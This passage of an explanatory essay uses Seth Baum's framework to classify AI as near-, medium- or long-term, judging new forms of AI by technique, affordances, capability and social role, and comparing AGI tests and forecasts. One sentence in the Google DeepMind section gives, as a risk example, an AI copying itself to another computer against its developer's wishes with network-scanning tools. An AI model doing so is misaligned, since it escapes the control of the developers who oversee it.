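Baum's example of a system beyond the boundary is an autonomous weapon, which uses AI to select targets and fire on them. The difficulty is telling acceptable targets from unacceptable ones, such as enemy combatants from civilians. In 2020 Baum wrote that near-term AI could not do this adequately but medium-term AI might be able to.

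The readiness ratings of that year give some indirect support. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues rated facial recognition at only 1 to 3 in bad light, at awkward angles or when part of the face was hidden, and accuracy in some of those cases was as low as 30–50%. A battlefield has all of these problems. Recognising a face is also easier in one respect than judging a person's status in a war, because a face has a fixed identity, while status can depend on what the person is doing. For example, a soldier may be surrendering, or a civilian may be carrying a rifle to protect a farm. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also gave a rating of 1 to 3 to software that had to model other people's goals in a negotiation.

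The test therefore gives the same result as Baum for May 2020. A team could have assembled a weapon that fired at whatever its software classified as an enemy, but making the classification good enough would have required solving an open research problem.

The autonomous weapon's December 2026 label depends on evidence that is harder to get than taxi data. The weapon would have to be tested in realistic conditions, with civilians present or convincingly simulated, against an agreed limit on how often it may be wrong. Armed forces have good reasons to keep the results secret. Use in a war would not show that the weapon works well enough, because an army can deploy one that discriminates badly. General progress in AI makes a solution more plausible than it was in 2020, but without trial results it is safer to leave this weapon in the medium term.

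### Models that companies have not released

A company may finish training a model and then decide not to release it, perhaps because it is too dangerous or too expensive to run. Such a model exists, but it may have no clear path to deployment.

Baum's definition covers AI that "already exists or is actively under development" and adds the condition of a clear path. This condition most naturally applies only to systems still under development, so an unreleased model would be near-term because it already exists. This reading also fits the definition's purpose, which is to separate what developers can build from what they cannot.

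Carmakers had a similar problem before 2020. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues describe a system that Audi presented in 2017, which could drive a car in traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Audi had trouble selling it because there was no clear legal framework for such cars, and had given up on it by April 2020. That November, Honda received approval in Japan for a comparable system. Calling Audi's system medium-term in May 2020 would have suggested that the technology still had to be invented, when it mainly lacked legal approval.

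Still, people who study AI's effects on the public need to know whether the public can use a model. The simplest solution is to record both whether the model exists and who can use it. A model that only a company's staff can use may also affect the outside world, for example by helping them build the next model.

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to locate the boundary. Waymo's early riders had signed agreements not to discuss their trips, so in May 2020 the company knew much more than the public about how well the cars worked. An outsider's list of near-term AI is therefore likely to be too short, and it may need correcting years later.

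### Two ways to be wrong

People can think a problem needs only routine work when it needs a breakthrough. The analyst who expected 10 million self-driving cars by 2020 seems to have made this mistake, at least about cars that could drive almost anywhere. The error shows up slowly, as missed deadlines, rising costs and shrinking ambitions. Starsky's chief executive, for instance, blamed the company's collapse partly on "exponential increases" in the cost of improving its AI. But a late project may only be short of money or waiting for a permit, so one has to find out what is holding it up. A missed deadline also rarely proves the optimists wrong, because they can always say the work needs more time.

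The opposite mistake is to think that a system needs a breakthrough when routine engineering would be enough. A single working system is enough to show the mistake. For example, anyone who thought in May 2020 that all driverless taxis were far off was wrong about Phoenix, where a driverless taxi service opened to the public that October.

Early arrival alone doesn't prove that the medium-term label was wrong, because a real breakthrough can come quickly. Szilard's came the day after Rutherford dismissed atomic energy. One has to look at how developers built the system. If they used methods available at the reference date, it was near-term all along, but if they needed an idea that nobody had then, the medium-term label was right.

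## Deciding whether a system is a new form of AI

The medium term starts when developers build something that was not near-term AI at the reference date. Baum's *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* illustrates this with two sketches in which presentists' interest falls over time and futurists' interest rises. The caption defines "new forms of AI built" only by referring back to the definition of near-term AI, so a new form of AI is any AI that, at the reference date, did not exist and had no clear path to being built.

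This leaves open how different a system has to be to count as new. Suppose nobody in 2020 knew how to halve the errors of the best translation program, and a breakthrough in 2022 made it possible. The improved program would count as a new form of AI, although its users would see the same kind of program with fewer mistakes. Baum left such questions to others, explaining in a two-sentence placeholder section on medium-term techniques that the computer science of AI is outside his expertise.

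The medium-term AI hypothesis depends partly on what counts as a new form of AI, because medium-term AI should be different enough to be new but similar enough to keep presentists interested. Too strict a standard will leave the medium term empty, while too loose a standard will include ordinary software updates.

### Four criteria

There are at least four ways to judge whether a system is new.

| Criterion | What counts as new | What does not count |
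|---|---|---|
| Technique | A different architecture or training method | The same model made larger |
| Affordances | New tools, lasting memory or power to act | Better text from a system that only writes text |
| Capability | Doing tasks that no earlier system could do reliably | Doing the same tasks more cheaply |
| Role in society | Going beyond the decisions that existing people and organisations make | Helping a doctor make the usual decisions |

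Engineers can apply the technique criterion most directly, because they can compare two systems' architectures (how each network's units connect) and training methods (how developers adjust those connections). It is harder to decide how big a change must be to count. Developers adjust their methods for nearly every model, so counting every adjustment would make nearly every model a new form of AI.

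Affordances are the things a system's surroundings allow it to do. A language model that can only draft emails becomes a different system when someone connects it to a mail server and lets it send them. Listing a system's tools and permissions shows its affordances, but not how well it uses them. AI systems could already act in the world by May 2020, when Waymo's taxis were driving around the Phoenix suburbs, but giving that power to a system that can attempt almost any task described in words would have been new.

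Futurists care most about capability. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), these models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes during testing and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. No AI could do that in May 2020. But capability usually improves over a series of models, so someone has to choose which tasks count and how reliably a system must do them.

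Fable and Mythos also show why analysts should specify what they are classifying. They share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and organisations that work in those fields can apply to use Mythos. The two are one system when classified by technique, but they may be quite different for a security researcher.

Parson and colleagues distinguish medium-term from near-term AI by its role in society. An AI that took control of a market outcome, which no single actor controls now, would count as new. They thought the AI of 2019 fitted so neatly into existing jobs and products by historical accident, because companies had built what they could sell immediately. Later uses might not fit in the same way.

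A role can change without any change in the technology. If a government let a program from 2020 set every citizen's taxes, the program would have a new role, but it would still be near-term AI because it already existed in 2020. Medium-term AI must therefore be new by the chosen criterion, and there must also have been no clear path to it at the reference date.

### Kuhn's and Dosi's paradigms

People often call a large change of technique a new "paradigm", a word that the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn popularized in his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. According to the encyclopedia entry *Thomas Kuhn*, he used it in a broad sense and a narrow one. In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything that researchers in a field share, including their theories, values, instruments and techniques. In the narrow sense, it is a particular achievement that other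 researchers treat as a model for their own work, such as Newton's *Principia*.

Scientists who share a paradigm spend most of their time on what Kuhn called normal science. They use familiar methods to work on puzzles they can reasonably expect to solve. Some puzzles remain unsolved despite repeated attempts, and if enough serious ones accumulate, scientists may lose confidence in the paradigm and replace it. Kuhn called this replacement a scientific revolution.

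Kuhn's normal science is similar to the work that produces near-term AI, which Baum described as straightforward applications of existing techniques. By analogy, a new form of AI might require a scientific revolution. However, Kuhn's theory is better for describing revolutions than for identifying one while it is happening. He thought there were no rules for weighing unsolved puzzles against solved ones, so reasonable scientists could disagree about whether to change paradigms.

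A system can also be a new paradigm in one sense of the word but not the other. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI introduced in May 2020, kept the shared methods of deep learning, so it was not a revolution in the broad sense. It was arguably a paradigm in the narrow sense, because other developers imitated it and worked on the questions it raised, such as how much better a larger model would be.

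The economist Giovanni Dosi adapted Kuhn's idea of a paradigm to technology in 1982. Cimoli and Dosi (1995), in *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development*, describe a technological paradigm as a body of knowledge, a shared view of how to improve things, and a basic model of the product. Some of the knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and can't fully write it down. Engineers mostly look for improvements close to the techniques they already use. The product therefore improves along a fairly regular path, or trajectory, as aircraft have in speed, range and take-off weight. A break in the trajectory usually means that the underlying knowledge has changed radically.

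Dosi's version is easier to apply to AI. If the people who built the last system know most of what they need to build the next one, the next system probably belongs to the same paradigm. This test can still miss an important change, because a team may keep nearly all its old knowledge and add one idea that greatly changes what its systems can do.

### How Google DeepMind defines the current paradigm

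The company Google DeepMind has published a definition of the paradigm behind today's leading AI. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe it as a set of technical approaches that build on three ideas:

- Developers scale up computation and data.
- Learning and search turn the computation and data into capabilities. Search here means trying out many possible moves or answers and looking for good ones.
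- New algorithms make learning and search more efficient.

They also include the software around a model, such as the tools it can use and the programs that turn it into an agent. Their examples range from large language models to DeepMind's own Go-playing program of 2016.

It is hard to think of a likely system that this definition would exclude. Shah and colleagues give two examples, AI that makes very little use of learning, which was common decades ago, and mind uploading, which means creating a computer emulation of a particular person. A better design that replaced the transformer would still fit the definition, because the third idea already covers algorithmic innovations. The transformer overtook an older design in computer vision once there was enough training data, and Shah and colleagues treat this as progress within the paradigm.

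So a system could in principle count as a new form of AI under this definition, but the systems developers are likely to build soon probably wouldn't. This makes the definition a poor way to find the start of the medium term. It suits its original purpose much better. Shah and colleagues wanted a safety research plan that would survive changes in tools and agent software, so they needed to know when AI would have changed so much that they had to start again. A broad definition is sensible for that purpose. Whether the paradigm will continue is a separate question.

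When they discuss particular risks, they make finer distinctions. They describe reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, as chatbots with "somewhat higher capabilities", and place the two on the same spectrum. Agents are different because they have new affordances. For example, an AI trying to copy itself to another computer against its developer's wishes could do so more easily with tools for scanning a network.

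A paradigm can also be defined more narrowly. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, uses Dosi's theory to describe a "Big Compute" paradigm, in which powerful models need large, expensive computing clusters that governments can track. Kembery thinks that small, cheap and openly available models may lead to a new paradigm. Shah and colleagues could treat a dangerous model trained on modest hardware as a gain in efficiency within the current paradigm, but Kembery would place it in the new one, because regulators who watch large data centres might never notice it.

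### From GPT-3 to teams of agents

The history of language models since May 2020 is a good test of the four criteria. The table lists what each kind of system added to the one before it, starting with what GPT-3 added to GPT-2.

| System | Technique | Affordances | Capability | Role in society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Mainly size | None | Learns many tasks from a few examples | None |
| Instruction-trained chatbots | Training on human feedback | None | Follow instructions more reliably | Help many more people with familiar tasks |
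| Reasoning models | Training to solve problems in steps | None | Solve harder problems | Little |
| Agents | Mostly software around the model | Tools, memory and power to act | Finish longer tasks | Take over some existing work |
| Teams of agents | Ways to coordinate many agents | A shared workspace and division of labour | Finish very large projects | Little so far |

OpenAI's researchers posted *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, their paper on GPT-3, on 28 May 2020, the day before Baum's paper appeared. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a workshop report, describes GPT-2 as "functionally similar" to GPT-3. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. OpenAI also increased the training text from 40 to 570 gigabytes. GPT-3 was much better at picking up a new task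 from a few examples, and the workshop's participants found it remarkable that this improvement came merely from scale.

GPT-3 therefore had new capabilities but hardly used a new technique. This difference does not affect its label for the end of May 2020, because GPT-3 already existed by then. It would matter if the reference date were February 2020, when Baum submitted the paper. Someone judging by technique would still call GPT-3 near-term, because enlarging a known design is straightforward, if expensive, but someone judging by capability could call it medium-term, because few people foresaw what the larger model could do.

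The model contradicted itself, lost coherence in long passages and had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge. Its developers expected that training a model only to predict text would eventually reach a limit and need a "different approach" to supplement it.

OpenAI tried one such approach in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The researchers trained GPT-3 further, using people's comparisons of its answers as a reward signal, and called the result InstructGPT. InstructGPT had the same architecture as GPT-3 but followed instructions more reliably, and raters found its answers more appropriate. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, was trained with a similar method.

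Instruction training changed the technique, but it probably does not pass the clear-path test. The GPT-3 paper had already listed fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (training by reward) and learning a model's goals from people as promising directions, and it cited a 2019 experiment on the second. Applying a known method to a bigger model is close to what Baum meant by a straightforward application. On this reading, the first chatbots trained this way were near-term AI as of May 2020, even if they surprised the public.

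Reasoning models are a harder case. Developers such as OpenAI, which released its first in 2024, used reinforcement learning to train them to work through problems in steps. The components were not new, since DeepMind's Go program had already used extra computation to search for better moves. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and in May 2020 nobody had shown that a language model could become much better at mathematics or programming by practising long chains of reasoning. Reasoning models are therefore medium-term by the technique criterion, though someone who gives more weight to the older components could reasonably disagree.

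Whether a system belongs to the medium term depends on how much it differs from the AI of the reference date, May 2020. Assessors should therefore compare each model with the AI of that date as well as with the previous model. Shah and colleagues are right that a reasoning model is not very different from a chatbot, but many small steps can add up to a big difference. GPT-3 could not reliably answer simple questions, and six years later its successors were solving problems in physics.

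Agents differ most clearly from earlier language models in their affordances. The GPT-3 paper suggested that a virtual assistant might be better thought of as taking "goal-directed actions", but the researchers had no working example. A model that loses track of a long passage is also poorly suited to a task with a hundred steps. Developers were building agents from language models by about 2023, but making them reliable took longer. The early agents were new in their affordances, and in May 2020 there was no clear path to a reliable one.

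In 2026 Anthropic took this further with a team of 1,000 agents, one leading and 999 helping. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how the team produced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had proved in 1995 without a computer checking every step. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work, and no researcher directed them during the run. They finished in 28.7 hours. An earlier effort with dozens of agents had taken 11 days and relied on a specialised platform and a researcher's guidance.

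The comparison of times makes the larger team look slightly better than it should, because that team had a list of 60 statements to prove, 47 smaller results from the earlier effort, and a newer model. Still, the agents organised a huge project using general-purpose tools, which no AI could have done in 2020.

It is less clear whether a team of agents is a new form of AI. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes true multi-agent systems as "still in their infancy". Agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, making a clear request and getting a clear result, but they have trouble dealing with each other as independent equals. The team that worked on Fermat's theorem had a leader and helpers, which is the easier arrangement. That team looks more like a large extension of existing agents than a separate invention.

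Its role in society was not new either. People chose the theorem, and mathematicians had long wanted a computer-checkable proof of it. Anthropic expects some institutions will eventually consist only of agents, where agents are faster or cheaper than people. Such an institution could meet Parson and colleagues' standard, especially if it made decisions that no person or organisation makes now.

### When the medium term began

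The start of the medium term depends heavily on the criterion.

| Criterion | First new form after May 2020 | Start of the medium term |
|---|---|---|
| Technique, by Google DeepMind's definition | None | Not yet |
| Technique, counting new training methods | Reasoning models | 2024 |
| Affordances | Agents built from language models | About 2023 |
| Capability | Depends on the task chosen | For helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 |
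| Role in society | Probably none | Probably not yet |

These dates are approximate, and the technique and affordance dates depend on judgements about what had a clear path in 2020. If instruction training did not have a clear path after all, the date for new training methods moves back to 2022. The capability date comes from VentureBeat's report on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and choosing an easier task could make it several years earlier.

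Combining the criteria doesn't remove the disagreement. The medium term had begun by about 2023 if a system needs to be new in only one respect, but it has probably not begun if a system needs to be new in all four.

The choice of definition affects what one can learn from the years since 2020. Someone who uses the Google DeepMind definition has no medium-term AI to study, and so can't use those years to test Baum's hypothesis about it. With the affordance criterion, one can study more than three years of agents, asking whether presentists and futurists both found them important and how much they had in common with earlier AI.

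### Choosing the criterion first

It is best to choose a criterion before classifying any systems, because otherwise people can choose whichever one supports the conclusion they already prefer. Even when they agree on every fact about the systems, one person can cite the architecture to argue that AI has barely changed, while another cites the mathematics to argue that it has changed completely. A similar problem arises in comparisons between countries. According to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, Murdick and others found that the definition of AI research affects the measures people use to judge which country is ahead.

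A definition can also make the assessment of continuity circular. If medium-term AI must by definition use a new technique, anyone who asks whether techniques carried over from the near term will find some change, because the definition guarantees it. Defining medium-term AI by its role in society causes the same problem when asking whether social issues carried over. Capability is less troublesome, since a system can cross a threshold gradually or suddenly, but people still have to set the threshold in advance.

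Affordances are the best choice for testing Baum's hypothesis. They leave open whether a system's techniques are old, its capabilities grew smoothly or its social effects are familiar, because an agent can have new powers in any of these cases. Tools and permissions are also fairly easy to check. The main weakness is that a badly designed agent with many tools would qualify, so it is sensible to also require that the system use its new powers reliably enough to do useful work.

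Other purposes call for other criteria. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* distinguishes between defining AI to build it, to study its effects and to regulate it. An engineer deciding what to learn next may care mainly about technique. A regulator usually needs to know what a system can do and how it affects people, whatever its architecture.

A criterion fixed in advance may turn out to be a poor one. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", which it defined by a fixed speed. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade. A criterion for new forms of AI may need updating too. Whoever changes it should announce the change and reclassify earlier systems, so that a system doesn't become "new" only because the criterion changed.

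## Deciding when long-term AI has been built

The medium term ends when somebody builds an AI with at least human-level general intelligence. Researchers have proposed many tests for that, and a model can pass some of them while failing others.

### Human-level or transformative AI

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* groups 101 definitions of advanced AI into four families, based on the AI's form, the path developers take to it, its effects on society, and its most dangerous abilities. The term "human-level general intelligence" describes the AI itself, while the main alternative, "transformative AI", describes its effects. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

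Baum rejected transformative effects as a boundary because the words were vague and existing AI arguably qualified. The choice changes the label of some systems. Here are three imaginary ones, assuming that none had a clear path at the reference date:

| System | Human-level boundary | Transformative boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow programs that replace a third of office workers | Medium-term | Probably long-term |
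| An AI that can design a pandemic virus but little else | Medium-term | Long-term if someone uses it |
| A human-level AI that is too expensive to use widely | Long-term | Not yet long-term |

Job losses are a difficult case for Baum. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh listed wide-scale job losses as a long-term issue separate from superintelligence, which suggests that narrow AI could belong to the long term. In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Baum replied that the most widespread losses may require AGI. He cited the writer Martin Ford, who found it hard to imagine what jobs would remain if machines could think and conceive new ideas as well as people. This is a good answer for the loss of nearly all jobs, but programs that replaced a third of office workers would still be medium-term AI, however much hardship they caused.

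Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, also separate AGI from its effects. They use "Replacement AI" for AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They have other names for AI that could engineer a pandemic or attack power grids, and they note that such systems could arrive before or after AGI. The human-level boundary is therefore a poor warning sign for catastrophes. But people can apply it as soon as a machine exists, without waiting years to see how society changes.

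### Levels of AGI

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed one of the best-known tests in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They rate a system's performance separately from its generality. Performance has five levels:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert | Better than about 90% of skilled adults |
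| Virtuoso | Better than about 99% of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

A system can reach any of these levels at one job or across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A chess program, for example, is superhuman but narrow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) reports that Morris and colleagues placed leading language models at "Emerging AGI". The next level, "Competent AGI", is closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

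They also rate autonomy separately, so a system that only answers questions could be an AGI if its answers were good enough on enough subjects.

The levels are hard to use because Morris and colleagues described what a good set of tests would need but did not supply one, so someone still has to choose the tasks. A model might beat the median accountant and translator but do worse than the median event planner, and people can disagree about how many such failures a general system may have.

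### Scoring ten human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To test for it, they use Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities and underlies most modern intelligence tests. They adapted such tests for AI and scored ten abilities, each worth up to 10% of the total, with 100% meaning AGI.

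| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

On the project's website, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for these two models in August 2026.

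The scores of zero for storing memories are the most important result. A person in a new job remembers yesterday's corrections and gradually gets better at the work. GPT-5 did not change after training, so it could only keep notes in the text it was working on. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", a strength that hides a weakness. When a task depends on weeks of experience, keeping notes this way takes a lot of computation and becomes unreliable.

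In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Khoja and Hiscott judged that long-term memory needed a breakthrough about as big as the first reasoning models, but that ordinary research and engineering would probably fix the other gaps. Khoja helped write the definition. If they were right, AGI by this definition still needed a major breakthrough in late 2025, so it had no clear path.

Hendrycks and colleagues admit that the total can mislead. A model with 90% overall and nothing for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) offers a way to make weak abilities count for more, using an adjustable exponent, p. If x₁ to x₁₀ are the ten scores as fractions of full marks, the total is a generalised average:

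AGIₚ = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 scores 57%. When p is 0.5, GPT-5 scores about 49%. As p approaches 0, its score falls to zero, because no strength can make up for an ability that is completely missing. Choosing p means judging how much a strong ability can compensate for a weak one.

It is also uncertain whether tests designed for people measure the same abilities in machines. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes research in which language models' scores on human psychological tests did not predict how the models ranked on related practical tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions. The paper also reports that, on one set of four benchmarks, a single underlying factor accounted for 92% of the variation between models in 2023–2024, but only 64% after reasoning models arrived.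 Models had begun to differ in their particular strengths as well as in overall strength, so the table of ten scores is more informative than the total.

### Minimal AGI and the Einstein test

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and one of Morris's co-authors, uses "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. The agent does not have to match the best experts or make great discoveries. But an AI that was brilliant at mathematics and failed at something most people find easy would not qualify.

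Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, holds AGI to a stricter standard: it must have the full range of human cognitive abilities, including those behind great scientific discoveries. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reports that Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which developers would train an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

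Almost no human could pass the Einstein test, so it is much harder than "human-level" suggests. It could also be too easy, because a system that was excellent at physics and poor at everything else might pass, so it would work best as part of a broader assessment. Developers would also have to remove every trace of later physics from the training data, which would be difficult with text from the internet.

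### Applying the tests to GPT-6 Astra

Most of the public argument in 2026 was about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its most striking result was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which the player has to work out the goal and the rules by trying things. The benchmark comes from a research programme started by François Chollet, who defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills.

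The AGI Society reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between moves. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it had expected AI to need substantially more exploration than people even when it solved a game. But it warns that a near-perfect score is not proof of AGI.

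Astra's other scores are uneven, with 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. A skilled person might also fail many of these tasks, so the scores do not directly show how Astra compares with people, but they make it unlikely that Astra is reliable across most office work.

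| Standard | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|
| Learning unfamiliar games as efficiently as people | Yes, with software that preserves its reasoning |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Unclear without an agreed set of tasks |
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | Doubtful, because its abilities are so uneven |
| An AGI score of 100% (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Probably not, because of long-term memory |
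| The full range of human abilities (Hassabis) | No |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 solved open problems in physics but would probably get similar results. Legg's standard and the AGI score depend on what AI does worst, and those solutions are evidence of how good it is at its best.

Public tests also leave out models that companies have not released. The AGI Society notes that an unreleased OpenAI model, more capable than Astra, produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify the proof. This work is not evidence that Astra alone is an AGI. But long-term AI starts when somebody builds it, so a company could cross the boundary before the public can test its model.

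### Whether AGI already exists

Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that people might one day see GPT-6 Astra as the arrival of AGI. He left users to decide whether it met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Others have argued in more detail that AGI exists.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, believes long-term AI has existed since the first large language models. He told Musser that generality and level of intelligence are separate, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the early language models were general but barely articulate. He argues that predicting the next word requires so much knowledge of the world that a model that learns to do it can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. This is a good argument that language models are general, but Baum's boundary also requires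 human-level performance, which the early models lacked.

The consultancy Forrester makes a different case in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. It published its criteria (learning new skills, collaborating, and building software tools) in August 2025, a year before Astra, so it can't have designed them to suit the model. Forrester concluded that Astra had reached the first of four stages, partly because the model wrote its own code libraries while playing the ARC games. However, that stage only requires a system to work effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, and most people would expect more of a general intelligence. Forrester also observed that Astra lost what it had learned in a session when the session ended.

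When Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus accused him of offering "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus prefers a test he designed with Miles Brundage, in which success at eight of ten very different tasks would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester objects that several of the tasks seem closer to tests of superintelligence than of AGI.

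Two researchers who worked on AGI long before the field became popular are also unconvinced. Joscha Bach says that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. This is mainly a complaint about how models acquire their abilities, whereas a capability boundary depends on what they can do once they have them. Ben Goertzel says that Astra only does faster what he could do himself. That is an odd reason to deny that Astra is human-level, since an accomplished researcher's abilities are a fairly high human standard. His other complaint, that Astra lacks a creative spark, is more relevant but difficult to test.

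Astra had probably not crossed Baum's boundary. An ordinary adult can learn a job over several months and remember it, and an AI that cannot do this lacks a basic part of human intelligence. The main uncertainty is how well a model can compensate for this with notes and other software. If a future model could do a year's work in an unfamiliar job this way, it would be hard to argue that its memory was still a serious defect.

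### Whether "AGI" has a shared meaning

Aguilera Briones thinks better evidence alone will not settle such disputes, because people use "AGI" to mean several things. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* groups the definitions into five families by what they measure: performance on tasks, ability to replace workers, position on a scale such as Morris's, a profile of human abilities, and efficiency at learning new skills.

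Aguilera Briones then used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to apply them to the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many individual tasks. Only the performance family supported the claim. The result for the economic family was unclear without evidence about AI replacing workers, and the other three families did not support the claim. The claim seems stronger than it is because it uses the "well-educated adult" standard from Hendrycks and colleagues without their requirement that AI match that adult across all ten abilities.

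One of these results soon became outdated. The best entry in a 2025 competition had scored only 24% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier version of the games Astra almost completed. New evidence can therefore change whether long-term AI has been built under a particular definition, but it cannot determine which definition to use.

The choice of definition can also affect money and power. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Under that definition, a narrow product could count as AGI while an unprofitable human-level machine would not. Aguilera Briones worries that whoever controls the definition can influence investment and regulation by deciding when AGI has "arrived". He therefore wants public institutions to be able to challenge and revise the definition.

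This is a strong argument against asking whether AGI exists without defining it, but a weaker one against using a human-level boundary at all. Two people who disagree about what "AGI" means can still agree on whether a model would get 100% on a specified set of tests.

### What forecasters are forecasting

Baum's first figure plots the dates by which respondents to four surveys expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of advanced AI. Baum's survey with Ben and Ted Goertzel was about superhuman AI, and the other three were about human-level AI. Sandberg and Bostrom's respondents gave a median 50% date of 2050 for human-level machine intelligence. Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could do most professions at least as well as a typical person, and got 2040. Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and got about 2061.

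Baum doubted that the respondents, mostly computer scientists, were experts on this question, and suggested that there may be no experts on it. He still took the early dates seriously, and said that long-term AI might appear within 25 years.

AI Impacts used the same demanding description in its 2023 survey, whose median was 2047. The respondents also gave a 10% chance by 2027.

The expert panel's median forecast of 2050, made in spring 2026, was for when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). To count, a system had to meet the panel's limits on performance and cost, be commercially available, and succeed in every mainly non-physical occupation.

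The 2050 date also assumes that this happens before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the chance conditional on that assumption has to reach 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. This is halfway between 50% and 75%, which the panel expected to reach in 2050 and 2065, so the overall median is about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from different answers.

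| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's survey | A machine can do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues' survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | About 2061 |
| AI Impacts' 2023 survey | The same | 2047 |
| 2026 expert panel | Most panellists agree that a cheap, commercial AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
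| Khoja, 2025 | A company releases a model with an AGI score above 95% | End of 2028 |
| Legg | Someone builds minimal AGI | 2028 |
| Hassabis, 2026 | AI has the full range of human abilities | 2028 or 2029 |

The dates are for a 50% chance, except that Hassabis simply expects AGI within two to three years. Khoja also gave an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Legg has given even odds for 2028 since long before language models became useful.

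The panel may be too cautious. In April and May 2026, its experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluator METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd found similar underestimates in other forecasts. But the panel's definition requires fast progress in every occupation, and progress in other occupations may be slower than in software.

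The panel's experts also estimated when AI might become transformative, giving on average a 35% chance that by 2040 it would be at least as important as agriculture. Their conditional dates imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The medium term could therefore end earlier if its boundary is defined by transformative AI rather than by AGI as the panel defined it.

### How long the medium term lasts

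The length depends on what counts as a new form of AI and what counts as human-level. Three combinations give very different answers:

| Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Agents built from language models (about 2023) | An AGI score above 95% (end of 2028, by Khoja's estimate) | 5 or 6 years |
| Reasoning models (2024) | The expert panel's AGI (2050) | 26 years |
| A technique outside Google DeepMind's current paradigm (not yet) | GPT-6 Astra, if it is AGI (September 2026) | None |

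In the last combination, developers reach long-term AI before they build anything that counts as new, so there is no medium term. Agüera y Arcas's view also leaves no medium term after May 2020, because he thinks the first language models were already AGI.

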